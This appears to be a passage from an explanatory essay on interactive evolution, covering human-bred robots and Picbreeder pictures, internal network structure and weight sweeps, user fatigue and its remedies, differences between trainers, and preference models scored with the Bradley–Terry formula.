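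They compared this with two kinds of automatic search. One used a general fitness function that could trap robots at an obvious local optimum, and the other used a more specific function designed to remove the trap. The demonstrations beat most, but not all, of the automatic variants. This limits the case for human input, since a researcher who already understands the trap may be able to write a function that avoids it.

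A poor demonstration can also hold evolution back. In *Assisting Machine Learning Through Shaping, Advice and Examples*, Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen describe how their OpenNERO system split routes steered by students into ten-step segments. The system tested a network on each segment in order, moving to the next if the network stayed close to the route and training it on the current segment if it strayed too far. Part of a network's fitness came from the share of segments it matched, so networks were rewarded for copying the student as well as for reaching the target.

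Evolution with examples did worse than unaided evolution at catching a moving target, because the students' first examples helped little and the students lost time before they found better ones. A recorded route leads to where the target was during the demonstration, but the target may be somewhere else on the next attempt. Copying worked better for walking round a wall, where one good route is enough.

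Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) use human ideas only at the start, by adding people's designs for legged robots to the first population. They reason that people bring creativity and knowledge of the problem but usually explore a narrower range of designs than evolution does. Automatic selection can later remove a bad idea, whereas a trainer can keep it in the population by continuing to reward it.

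### A crowd that drew robots

The clearest case of people finding something that automatic search missed comes from a study in which they designed the robots' bodies. Wagy and Bongard (2015), in *Combining Computational and Social Effort for Collaborative Problem Solving*, recruited unpaid volunteers through Reddit. Each volunteer drew a robot by joining dots on a five-by-five grid, and the program turned the lines into body segments with motorised joints. The volunteer then pressed a button to search for a way of moving that would take the robot as far as possible in 15 seconds. Each press randomly changed which joints swung in step and which swung in opposition.

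The program randomly assigned volunteers to one of two groups. Those in the first could see one another's robots and how far they had travelled, and could copy them, while those in the second saw only their own. In a third condition, an evolutionary algorithm based on NEAT designed the robots' bodies and movements without human help. Wagy and Bongard ran it 100 times under each of five settings, and gave each run about as many trials as the first group had used in total.

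The first group's best robot travelled 31.7 body-segment lengths. Under the most successful of the five settings, the best robot in an automatic run travelled about 15 on average, and the best from all 500 runs travelled 28.0. Sharing designs also helped. Wagy and Bongard took the top 30 designs from each human group and searched thoroughly for good ways to move them. Designs from the group that shared averaged 16.5 lengths, and those from people working alone averaged 14.5.

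Much of the advantage seems to come from symmetry. Only about two in a million possible bodies are perfectly symmetrical, but 25 of the first group's top 30 were, compared with one of the algorithm's. People working alone favoured symmetry from the start (23 of their first 30 designs), probably because most animals are symmetrical. Wagy and Bongard built the winning robot and found that it travelled further with symmetrical movements than with random asymmetrical ones.

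The volunteers designed the bodies as well as choosing which ones got more computing time, which is more than a trainer normally does. About 210 of them worked on a single design. Because the volunteers did both jobs, the study shows the combined value of human ideas and human selection, but not how much each contributed.

The experiment also had only one crowd. Because the volunteers could copy each other, their work amounts to a single run, and a second crowd might have settled on a worse design. Wagy and Bongard also suggest that the best bodies may be asymmetrical. If so, the preference for symmetry that helped the volunteers beat the algorithm would also have kept them at a local optimum.

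## What did a crowd choosing without a shared goal produce?

Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that ran from 2008 to about 2016, gave its users no task, whereas the volunteers who drew robots for Wagy and Bongard all tried to design a body that would travel as far as possible. Picbreeder's users published around 10,000 pictures, including skulls, butterflies, cars and apples, although the vast majority of the pictures the software could draw were shapeless blobs.

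A session began with 15 pictures, which were either random patterns or the offspring of something another user had published. The user picked one or more, and the program bred the next 15 from them. A user who liked the result could publish it under a title, and anyone else could then branch from it by starting a new session with it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the family tree of 9,758 published pictures. One line of descent runs from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The average session lasted a little over 20 generations, close to the limit Takagi set for user fatigue, but branching let a lineage continue long after its first user had stopped.

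Individual users had their own tastes and aims. One prolific user kept breeding clean, basic shapes, while others preferred insects or faces. But *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) reports that trying to breed a particular thing, such as a flower, was usually futile. Novices who expected nothing in particular often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations.

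### Networks that draw

Each picture comes from its own small neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). For each pixel, the program gives the network the x and y coordinates and the distance from the centre, and the network returns the pixel's brightness. For colour pictures, the network also returns hue and saturation.

The nodes apply functions that tend to produce regular patterns. A sine wave gives repeated stripes. A bell curve gives symmetry, as in this version:

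G(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

G is 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a node that depends on x only through G gives the same output on the left and the right. Picbreeder's networks began with five connections and one hidden node, and NEAT added more over the generations. The site left out NEAT's division into species because users chose the parents.

The only input to a network of this kind is a position in the frame, so the finished picture shows its output for every possible input. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, therefore treat the picture as the network's complete behaviour. A maze robot's trail, by contrast, shows only what the robot did on one run. Researchers can also draw the output of any hidden node as a picture to see how the network builds the final image step by step.

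### Aiming for a picture that already existed

Woolley and Stanley took six pictures from Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again, this time as targets. They used Picbreeder's own network type and mutation code but replaced the user with a fitness function. It compared each candidate with the target pixel by pixel, looking at brightness and at the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For each of these features, the difference between the candidate's value c and the target's value t was

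d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

and the fitness was 1 − err², where err is the average of d over all features. A run succeeded if fitness rose above 0.75. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15.

| Target | Successful runs | Generations, automated (average) | Generations, original | Connections, automated (average) | Connections, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
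| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

Users reached the Skull in 74 generations, so they and the program went through about 1,100 pictures. Each automated run tested 4.5 million pictures and failed. The fitness function was not clearly the cause. When Woolley and Stanley gave the program the correct wiring for the Simple picture and let it evolve only the weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, and half of the 20 did so within about 135 generations.

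They attribute this to deception. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users kept them because they were appealing in their own right. A program that rewards resemblance to a skull discards such pictures. A more accurate measure of resemblance would only make this worse, because it would penalise the doughnut more heavily.

These results do not show that people are better than automated search at reaching a set target, because the users never had to produce the Skull. They produced thousands of pictures, and the researchers chose the Skull as a target afterwards. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding it again from scratch is virtually impossible for a person too. Much of the difficulty comes from having to match one particular picture. Six of the 20 runs failed to reproduce even the Simple picture, a random pattern from the first generation that no human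 judgement had shaped.

Woolley and Stanley reply that Picbreeder's achievement is its steady supply of interesting pictures, and that it should not be judged by any single one. This is a fair description of what the crowd did, but it means Picbreeder should be compared with an automated search that also collects many interesting results. This experiment did not include such a search.

Quality-diversity algorithms keep the best candidate found so far in each of many categories, so a candidate that fails in one category can survive in another. Earle and colleagues note that this kind of exploration helps when the targets are Picbreeder images. The approach also works on sounds. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), an automatic classifier sorted evolving sounds into classes, and 63.2 per cent of new class champions were the offspring of a champion from a different class,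 compared with 17.9 per cent in an earlier study. Stepping stones are therefore useful to programs as well as people, provided something preserves them.

### Larger networks for simple pictures

Even the successful runs produced larger networks than the originals, with nearly five times as many connections on average for the Simple picture. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because the fitness function rewards any small change that brings the picture closer to the target. Each change needs a few new parts, so the network grows as these local fixes accumulate.

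Longer runs also give mutation more time to add parts, as in the maze experiments, but this does not seem to be the main reason here. The original had six functions. One run reached the Simple target with 17 functions after 440 generations, and another with 25 after 9,320 generations, a small difference for a run 21 times as long.

For the complicated pictures, the networks that people evolved were instead larger than the automated ones. The original Butterfly has 75 connections, while none of the ten failed networks that Woolley and Stanley display has more than 34. The automated runs may have failed partly because extra structure rarely improved the match immediately, so the networks never grew large enough. Small size is therefore a poor general measure of how well people chose.

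### Two skulls that look the same

Kumar and colleagues compared the Picbreeder networks that draw the Skull, a butterfly and an apple with new networks trained to copy those pictures by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard method in deep learning, repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error.

All three attempts to train a copy with the Skull's original wiring got stuck. The researchers therefore rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers that performed exactly the same calculation. They then gave a second network the same layout with random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps. Its image looked identical to the original.

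The two networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Separate nodes correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct internal patterns, and it mostly uses the same parts to draw both sides of the face. In the trained copy, almost nothing is symmetrical until the final output. Its nodes contain irregular, finely detailed patterns that combine to form a skull.

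Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several disconnected places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which each idea occurs once and can vary without affecting the rest. The Picbreeder apple is a clear example of a unified factored representation, with separate parts for the stem, the body and the background.

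### The weight-sweep test

A weight sweep shows what a single connection does by changing its weight in small steps, keeping everything else the same and redrawing the picture each time. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) developed the test for Picbreeder in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*. They moved each weight from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, which gives 61 pictures per connection, and labelled the connection by what changed in the pictures.

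Huizinga and colleagues' main example is a picture called Spotlight Casting Shadow. Some connections in its network change only the object's size, some only the shadow, and some only the spotlight. Others make the object and shadow grow or shrink together, as if the object were casting the shadow. Because people had to judge these effects by eye, the researchers also asked online workers who did not know the hypothesis to label the same network, and their labels were similar. They could run this check on only one picture.

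Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights in the networks that produce Picbreeder images. In the skull network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the apple network, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the copies trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually smears or breaks the picture.

Mutation also changes weights, so a sweep shows what children a picture could have. Two skulls may look the same to a user, but one would produce skulls with different expressions and the other would produce damaged ones. A trainer sees only the picture, but its hidden structure affects how much there will be to choose from in the next generation.

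Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, and say they tried to show both methods at their best while keeping the examples representative. They also published the full set for all three pictures. They checked two technical objections. Copies built from a more conventional type of node were just as disordered, and the difference remained when they varied random combinations of weights instead of one connection at a time.

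Another difference between the networks is harder to rule out. The layered layout connects every node to all those in the next layer. The evolved network has only 57 connections, so it must leave most of these links at zero, while gradient descent can use them all. Some of the disorder may come from the extra connections. The comparison also covers only three pictures, all well-known successes.

### Which cause produced the order?

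Human choice is one possible explanation. People like symmetry, and the Skull's ancestors became symmetrical between generations 20 and 36, before they looked like a face and well before they looked like a skull. Once a network has a symmetrical part, anything built on it tends to be symmetrical too. Kumar and colleagues think this order of discovery matters a great deal, since gradient descent optimizes directly for the finished skull, and nothing in that process favors establishing symmetry first.

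Users never saw the networks, so they could not have selected directly for good internal structure. Huizinga and colleagues suggest that they selected for it indirectly. A user looking at a door with a keyhole is more likely to keep a child in which the whole keyhole has grown than one in which scattered pixels have changed, so networks that produce coordinated changes leave more published descendants. Useful parts can also last a long time. A connection that controlled the keyhole in a picture called Doorknob was still in use 61 generations later, when it controlled the size of the object in Spotlight Casting Shadow. After another 35 generations, it controlled the shape of a standing man.

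Having no fixed target could have the same effect without any special human insight. If selection keeps changing direction, it favours networks that can change in many useful ways. The re-evolution experiment fits this idea, since the same algorithm built clumsier networks when it had a target. But the experiment replaced people who had no shared target with a program that had one, so it changed both who was selecting and whether there was a target.

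Novelty search has neither a target nor a human chooser, so it helps separate the effect of having no target from the effect of human choice. Woolley and Stanley cite earlier maze experiments in which novelty search found simpler networks than goal-directed search did. In their later maze experiment, however, its networks were about as large as those from the search along the correct path, while the networks people evolved were much smaller. When Huizinga and colleagues wrote, nobody had reported this kind of orderly variation in networks from novelty search or quality-diversity algorithms.

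NEAT's gradual growth must also help. It begins with networks too small to draw anything but simple patterns, so later parts have to build on those patterns. Networks trained by gradient descent instead start with all their connections in place and random weights. The bell curves and the distance input also make symmetry easy to find. But growth from small networks does not guarantee order. In the Picbreeder picture called Dolphin, most connections change the eye, snout, head and water all together.

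Huizinga and colleagues came closest to measuring what selection added to this growth. For each of 9,585 Picbreeder networks, they grew ten comparison networks from the same published parent, or from a minimal network if the picture had none. They applied NEAT's own mutations to these, without selection, until each had as many nodes and connections as the real network. They then measured modularity, the share of connections that fall inside clusters minus the share expected by chance.

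The real networks were more modular, with a median difference of 0.0039. This difference is tiny, but with so many networks, chance cannot explain it. Modularity also correlated with the number of times users branched from a picture and published the result, but the correlation was only 0.026, which accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation. Modularity is only a rough proxy for what the sweeps show, because a network can have clusters that do not match any visible feature. Even so, the difference would probably be larger if selection had made most Picbreeder networks as tidy as the Skull.

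This suggests survivorship bias. Huizinga and colleagues labelled 13 networks completely. Twelve were from the most-branched pictures on the site, and they chose the other, Spotlight Casting Shadow, because it seemed to have separate parts. Users are more likely to publish a descendant if the parent varies in interesting ways, so orderly variation is to be expected in the most-branched pictures. Huizinga and colleagues found some in all 13, but that is little evidence about the thousands of pictures that nobody built on.

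Survivorship is partly human selection, since later users decided which lineages continued. It explains how a crowd could produce some very well-organised networks without each user choosing well. It also means that someone who breeds a single picture in one session should not expect a network like the Skull's.

On this evidence, gradual growth and the lack of a shared target probably explain much of the result, while human taste decided which regular patterns survived. A better test would use NEAT throughout and compare four conditions: people choosing with a fixed target, people choosing without one, a program choosing with a fixed target, and a program choosing without one. Researchers would then sweep the weights of randomly chosen final networks and have people rate the results without knowing which condition produced them. Earle and colleagues' version of Picbreeder, in which AI models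 do the choosing, could supply one of the four conditions.

### Regular structure by gradient descent

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, obtained more regular networks without any human selection. They trained networks to copy the Picbreeder butterfly by gradient descent but added a second term to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = picture error + λ × reconstruction error

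The reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. In one version, the input is the pattern that a single hidden node produces over all 65,536 pixels. The autoencoder compresses this pattern to two numbers, with some help from a label giving the node's layer and function. It can rebuild regular patterns much better than irregular ones, so the extra term pushes the drawing network towards regular patterns. The strength of this push is set by λ, which was 0.1 in this version.

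The drawing network could reduce the reconstruction error just by making its nodes less active, so the program first rescales every pattern to the same average and spread. The autoencoder could also learn to reconstruct irregular patterns, which would remove the pressure on the drawing network to produce regular ones. The program therefore trains the autoencoder only on the quarter of the pixels it already reconstructs best.

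In the successful runs, many more nodes were symmetrical and some clearly outlined the butterfly. But results varied with the random starting weights, and the displayed networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than networks trained the ordinary way. Sheppard and colleagues judged these networks by how their internal patterns looked. That is weaker evidence than a weight sweep, because a node can produce a symmetrical pattern without giving useful control over any one feature.

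They also tested whether the extra term helps with learning. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after 96. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With a standard technique called weight decay, the network typically needed 98,000 steps to solve at least 99 per cent of new problems. Adding the best version of the new term cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the best version was 114 times faster than ordinary training, although two of its eight runs never reached 99 per cent, and another version succeeded in only one run of eight.

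The butterfly result weakens the case that human selection is necessary. It also weakens the case against fixed targets, because these networks had one throughout. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that an open-ended search might be needed, but Sheppard and colleagues now think a suitable extra term may be enough. People still influenced the outcome, because the researchers got the idea of rewarding regular patterns from the Picbreeder networks. The new networks also have their own styles. One version has many near-duplicate nodes, so it is regular but more redundant than the original.

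### From pictures to agents that act

Pictures are unusually well suited to human selection because a Picbreeder user sees everything the network does before choosing. A trainer watching a maze robot sees only one trail of at most 400 steps. If each of the robot's six distance sensors had only ten possible readings, there would be a million combinations, and almost none of them would occur on that run. So two robots can leave the same trail but behave differently in another maze.

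An agent's actions also affect what it senses next. A weight change that darkens one pixel leaves the rest of the picture as it was, but one that makes a robot turn slightly too late may send it into a wall and leave it in a corner for the rest of the run. Even a well-organised controller could therefore produce children that look broken, and a trainer might reject the networks that would be easiest to improve.

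Regularity is also harder to see in behaviour. The symmetry of a butterfly's wings is easy to see. A robot that uses the same parts to handle left and right turns has a comparable symmetry, but a trainer could notice it only if the maze included similar turns in both directions. Training in varied surroundings might help by letting the trainer see more of the behaviour being selected.

Woolley and Stanley argued in 2011 that their conclusions also apply to controllers. They asked how anyone knows that the best stepping stones to a pole-balancing robot are robots that balance poles increasingly well. Their experiment tested only pictures, however. The closest test with agents is their later maze study, based partly on Picbreeder. But users in that study were working towards a definite goal, and the researchers measured network size, which reveals little about whether a network's parts are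 reusable.

Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to language models, where the evidence is indirect. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate methods for what should be one skill. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but correct answers can't show whether its internal structure was more unified than GPT-3's, just as a perfect picture of a skull can't show how the network that produced it is organised.

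A weight sweep could test whether human selection produced reusable parts in the maze robots. Researchers would take robots bred by people and robots from automatic search, change one weight at a time, and run each altered robot from many starting points in several mazes. If human selection did produce reusable parts, changing a single weight should more often alter something recognisable in the robots bred by people than in the others, such as how closely the robot follows walls on either side, without ruining the rest of its driving.

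## How much do fatigue and differences between trainers matter?

Picbreeder's users could leave a lineage for others to continue, but a trainer who works alone has to finish before getting tired, bored or careless. Researchers call this decline user fatigue. Takagi's limit of 10 to 20 generations is a rule of thumb for normal use, and some people, such as Woolley and Stanley's maze users, have gone well beyond it.

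### What the limit costs

Fatigue limits the size of the population as well as the number of generations. A screen fits only so many pictures, and a trainer who hears sounds one after another can compare only as many as they remember. *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, gives 10 or 20 candidates as the standard population size, whereas automatic searches usually run large populations for hundreds of generations.

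With so few candidates, luck matters a great deal, and a trainer can fail without making a bad choice. Suppose that one child in 100 can make a turn that a maze robot needs. Over 20 screens of 12 robots each, there is a 9 per cent chance that no such child appears. If the trainer stops after ten screens, the chance rises to 30 per cent. If only one child in 1,000 can make the turn, there is a 79 per cent chance that none appears even in the full 20 screens.

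Early stopping also affects which technical improvements are useful. Some methods speed up a search only when it is already close to the best solution, and most sessions with a trainer end before that point. Takagi therefore recommends methods that make fast progress in the first few generations.

### Inconsistent choices

Tired trainers also become less consistent, which lowers r, the correlation between their impression and the trait they want, and slows the response to selection. Suppose a trainer rates the same robots twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at ρ. If the errors are random, they multiply r by √ρ. A drop in ρ from 0.81 to 0.36 during a session would reduce this factor from 0.9 to 0.6, so progress per generation would fall by a third.

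Ratings can also change because the trainer's standards do. People judge candidates against the others on the screen, so a robot that earned four points out of five on the first screen might earn two on the tenth. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, argue that relative scores suit selection better than absolute scores, which would weaken the selection pressure on the population. But the change in standards adds noise to the ratings when a program learns from old ones.

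Takagi cites simulations based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings but does not say how large the fluctuations were. Quiroz and colleagues, who used simulated users, give the clearest figures for the damage inconsistency does.

### Making each judgement easier

The simplest remedy for fatigue is a coarser rating scale. Takagi points out that people cannot reliably tell a candidate worth 62 points from one worth 63, so choosing between them is tiring. In tests with people, replacing a scale of 100 or more levels with one of five or seven significantly reduced fatigue. In simulations, the lost precision slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most people would have stopped. A coarser scale has little effect on the trainer's influence, because it mainly removes distinctions the trainer could not make consistently.

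Sounds are especially tiring to judge. Todoroki and Takagi (2000), in *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing*, had volunteers breed filters that made distorted speech easier to hear. Each listener rated 20 filters per generation for five generations. One version of the program marked the best filter from the previous generation for comparison. Of the 15 listeners, 12 had a preference, and 11 of those 12 found this version easier and less tiring. Eleven listeners had an opinion on speed, and nine of them thought this version reached a good result faster, a difference just short of statistical significance.

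A fixed reference should keep a trainer's standards steadier from one screen to the next, but it may also tie later choices to an early favourite, which would be a drawback if that favourite was a mistake.

Todoroki and Takagi tried two other changes. In one, the program played one filter at a time, moving to the next as soon as the listener had rated it. All nine listeners who had a preference found this less tiring, and they finished significantly sooner. In the other, 18 listeners compared three ways of choosing the test sentence. They found the program easiest to use when the sentence changed with each generation, which relieved the boredom without a significant loss of progress. Giving every filter a different sentence made the results worse, because listeners could no longer compare filters on the same sentence. In all these tests the listeners judged the results themselves, so the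 evidence is stronger on comfort than on quality.

Trainers can also compare candidates in pairs. A knockout tournament among 12 candidates takes 11 comparisons, but it ranks the losers unreliably because the second-best candidate may meet the best in the first round. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) avoids this problem by pairing each candidate with a challenger, which the program creates by combining other members of the population. The trainer chooses which of the two to keep. Each choice affects only one place in the population, whereas picking a single parent from a panel replaces the whole population.

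The 2009 paper presents this as much less tiring than comparing all the candidates at once. Pei and Takagi report that simulations confirmed faster progress, but tests of fatigue with people were still under way. Quiroz and colleagues describe a hearing-aid study in which people using a tournament needed about as many generations as with the usual method but found the comparisons easier.

Trainers can also guide the search by indicating which part of a candidate they like, which gives them more influence than choosing parents does. Takagi describes a system for reconstructing a remembered face in which users could freeze a feature they were happy with, so that crossover and mutation no longer changed it. Each step took 30 per cent longer, but the whole search took less time and the final faces were significantly closer to the target.

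### Asking for fewer judgements

Quiroz and colleagues reduced the user's work by estimating scores for candidates the user never saw. Their program kept a population of 100, showed nine and asked for the best one. It then scored every other candidate by its similarity to that pick.

They tested this on a toy problem in which each genome is a string of 100 bits and the goal is to have as many ones as possible. The score was

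score = 100 − number of positions that differ from the pick

If the pick has 60 ones, an exact copy of it scores 100. The perfect string, with 100 ones, differs from it in 40 places and scores only 60. The formula rewards similarity to every part of the pick, including its 40 zeros, and later picks have to correct this. Similarly, if a trainer picked a robot for the way it turned, unseen robots with similar genomes would score well even if they shared its slow speed rather than its way of turning.

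After 20 picks, the best strings averaged 70 ones. The conventional method, with a population of ten, did about equally well but needed 200 ratings. When each pick guided five generations of breeding instead of one, the average rose to about 76. Asking the user to name the worst candidate as well as the best did not consistently help, and it made the results worse when each pick guided ten or more generations.

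In these tests, a program replaced the human trainer and always chose the string with the most ones, unless the researchers added errors. The problem also suits the method, since each bit adds to the score separately and similar strings have similar scores. Similar neural networks can behave very differently, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to evolved robots.

Quiroz and colleagues imitated an inconsistent user by adding random errors to the number of ones the simulated user perceived. The table gives the average number of ones in the best strings when each pick guided five generations.

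| Typical size of error | Nine random strings shown | Nine top-scoring strings shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| 1 | 75.3 | 70.9 |
| 2 | 72.2 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 64.8 | 60.4 |

Random strings average 50 ones, with a standard deviation of 5, so the largest errors were about the same size as the initial differences between candidates. With errors that large, r would be about 0.71 on the first screen, and progress should slow by 29 per cent. The actual loss, measured from the starting average of 50, was 46 per cent with random strings and 60 per cent with top-scoring ones. The errors probably did more harm later in the run because the candidates had become more alike. Top-scoring strings also resembled one another from the start, which gave the user little chance to correct an earlier mistake. An inconsistent trainer may therefore do better with a varied panel than with the top-scoring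 candidates.

Another way to save effort is to limit what can appear on the screen. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) confines the search to one kind of picture, such as faces or shoes, which is meant to reduce the time users spend exploring. The trainer sees fewer useless candidates, but whoever chose the category has already made part of the selection.

### Predicting the trainer's score

A program can also learn to guess the trainer's ratings. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tried this with people scoring designs for a tiny vibrating machine part. Their predictor used four simple rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. It guessed the user's score correctly 77 per cent of the time on average, which they equate to a 51 per cent reduction in human effort.

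The predictor's random errors slow the search, as a tired trainer's do, but errors with a pattern bias it. If the predictor consistently overrates symmetrical designs, for example, the population will become more symmetrical even if the user does not care about symmetry.

Predictors can also work well without making the task less tiring. Takagi describes a system that displayed candidates roughly in order of their predicted scores, so that users could just compare neighbouring candidates. The predictions did well in simulations, but tests with people showed no significant reduction in fatigue.

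Other programs let the predictor choose parents for several generations between the user's selections. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) notes that the user then loses immediate control. The predictor may also follow the user's latest selection too closely or not closely enough.

A new trainer's first few choices give a predictor very little data. Pei and Takagi store models of earlier users and compare their predictions with the new trainer's first ratings. The program uses the closest match until it has enough data on the new trainer. This saves work at the start, but another user's taste then influences the early generations, from which all later ones descend. Quiroz and colleagues warn that a borrowed model can hinder the search when people's preferences vary.

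### Why researchers simulate users

Pei and Takagi, who counted 1,267 papers on interactive evolution up to 2017, recommend simulated users for developing new methods. Comparing two methods takes many repeated runs, and real people do not give the same answers each time. In one of their examples, the simulated user is a formula with four smooth peaks, and the search has to find the highest. The program can round the formula's output to a few levels to imitate a rating scale.

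A formula like this can show that a method needs fewer judgements, but not that the judgements are less tiring. The published research is also scattered. According to *A comprehensive survey on interactive evolutionary computation* (2024), nobody had surveyed the whole field since Takagi in 2001.

### How much trainers differ

Kamalian and colleagues also tested four machine-learning methods that learned their own rules from examples. All four did well in validation tests but less well on the users' test data, because people scored the designs so differently. Some of this variation may not matter for evolution, since it affects the outcome only when people rank the designs differently. If one user gives every design two points fewer than another does, both would still rank the designs in the same order and choose the same parents.

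In a study by Pei and Takagi, three people with schizophrenia and five healthy students used interactive evolution to light a computer-generated scene so that it looked happy, and then so that it looked sad. Another 33 people compared the eight trainers' results two at a time. Pei and Takagi suggest that the patients had particular difficulty recognising a happy impression. With only three patients, the study can't separate an effect of the illness from ordinary differences in taste or skill.

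The same person may also choose differently in different conditions. When people bred hearing-aid settings, the results differed depending on whether they were listening to speech or music. Changing the speaker or adding background noise made little difference. A fair comparison between trainers therefore requires that they all judge the same material.

There is little evidence that experts choose better than novices. In Takagi's lighting experiment, only the novices clearly benefited from interactive evolution. However, Pei and Takagi describe a professional architect who used a floor-planning system and found a type of layout that he did not usually consider. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that the method can give experts ideas even if they don't need help carrying them out.

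### Do better players make better trainers?

In *Training Intelligent Agents Using Human Internet Data*, Sklar, Blair and colleagues provide some evidence on whether expert players make the best trainers for game-playing agents. They used Tron, a game in which two players leave solid trails behind them and try not to crash. They trained a neural network to imitate each of 58 people who had played more than 500 games online. The training program replayed the person's games, had the network predict every move and corrected its mistakes.

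The best player produced the best network, but someone who won only 2 per cent of their games produced a network that won 50 per cent, and some good players produced poor networks. Of the 58 networks, 19 won more often than the people they had learned from. Sklar and colleagues explain that a player may make nine good moves and then lose the game with a bad one, and a network can still learn from the nine. Some of the 19 may also have done better than their trainers because a win rate as low as 2 per cent is easy to exceed.

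The study therefore does not show that better players generally make better trainers. It also tests a different skill from choosing parents, because its players unknowingly taught by example. A trainer in interactive evolution has to recognise good play but does not have to be able to play well.

Deep TAMER, a system that learns from a person's feedback, comes closer to testing this skill, although it does not use evolution. The U.S. Army's *Researchers develop new tools to train robots* reports that after 15 minutes of feedback, agents beat their amateur trainers at a bowling video game and, on average, also beat an expert player. People can evidently train an agent to play better than they do, but this result does not show whether better players would have given more useful feedback.

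### One person or a crowd

The Tron records also allow a rough comparison between individuals and groups. In *It Takes a Virtual Village* (2002), Sklar divided the same 58 players into ten groups by how often they won, and trained one network on each group's combined games. Sklar later wrote, in *Toward a Unified Theory of Human-Agent Modeling*, that this worked better than training on individuals and produced networks that reliably played at their trainers' level.

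Two things weaken this result. The groups supplied more games than any individual could, so the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from combining several people. The 2002 paper also ranked the groups and the networks separately by win rate before comparing them, so the two rankings could match even if a weak group had produced a strong network.

In Quiroz and colleagues' simulations, sharing candidates with other users moderately improved the results. A user who saw nine of their own candidates and nine from others did about as well as one who saw 18 of their own. These simulated users all wanted the same thing, so sharing mainly gave each user more good candidates to choose from. Hornby and Bongard found that a second user can make the results worse if the two disagree.

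Whether averaging trainers' ratings would help depends on what the trainers have in common. Suppose that each trainer's impression of a robot has a correlation of 0.4 with how close it gets to the goal. If the rest of each impression is unrelated to the other trainers' impressions, averaging ten trainers' ratings raises the correlation to 0.81, because their individual tastes largely cancel out.

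But suppose all ten trainers also like smooth trails, so that each one's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with smoothness, and that smoothness is unrelated to closeness. Averaging their ratings raises the correlation with closeness only from 0.40 to 0.44, and the correlation with smoothness from 0.80 to 0.88. Together, the trainers would still breed mainly for smooth trails, and slightly faster than one trainer would.

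## What changes when a model does the choosing?

A model can judge thousands of candidates without the fatigue that limits a human trainer. Some programs use a preference model, which learns from a person's recorded choices and then predicts new ones or makes them in the person's place. Others use a general-purpose language model, which chooses by following written instructions and needs no choices from a trainer. With either kind of model, the search can run much longer, which also gives it more chances to find candidates that the model misjudges.

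### Turning choices into scores

Suppose a trainer has compared a set of robots two at a time. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, gives each robot a score, s, and assumes that the chance of the trainer preferring one to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A's score is higher by 1, e^(−1) is 0.37 and the chance is 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

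To fit the formula, a program looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If the trainer preferred A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If A won every comparison, the gap would be infinite, so programs usually add a small penalty for large scores. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to evolve answers to programming problems, with a language model as the judge. Each of its 20 candidates is compared with only four others per round, so a simple count of wins would favour those with weak opponents. The formula corrects for this by giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

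These scores apply only to candidates that somebody has compared. To judge new ones, a preference model has to calculate the score from the candidate itself, often with a neural network. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error on each recorded choice, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The error is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen candidate 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. Reward models in RLHF commonly learn this way.

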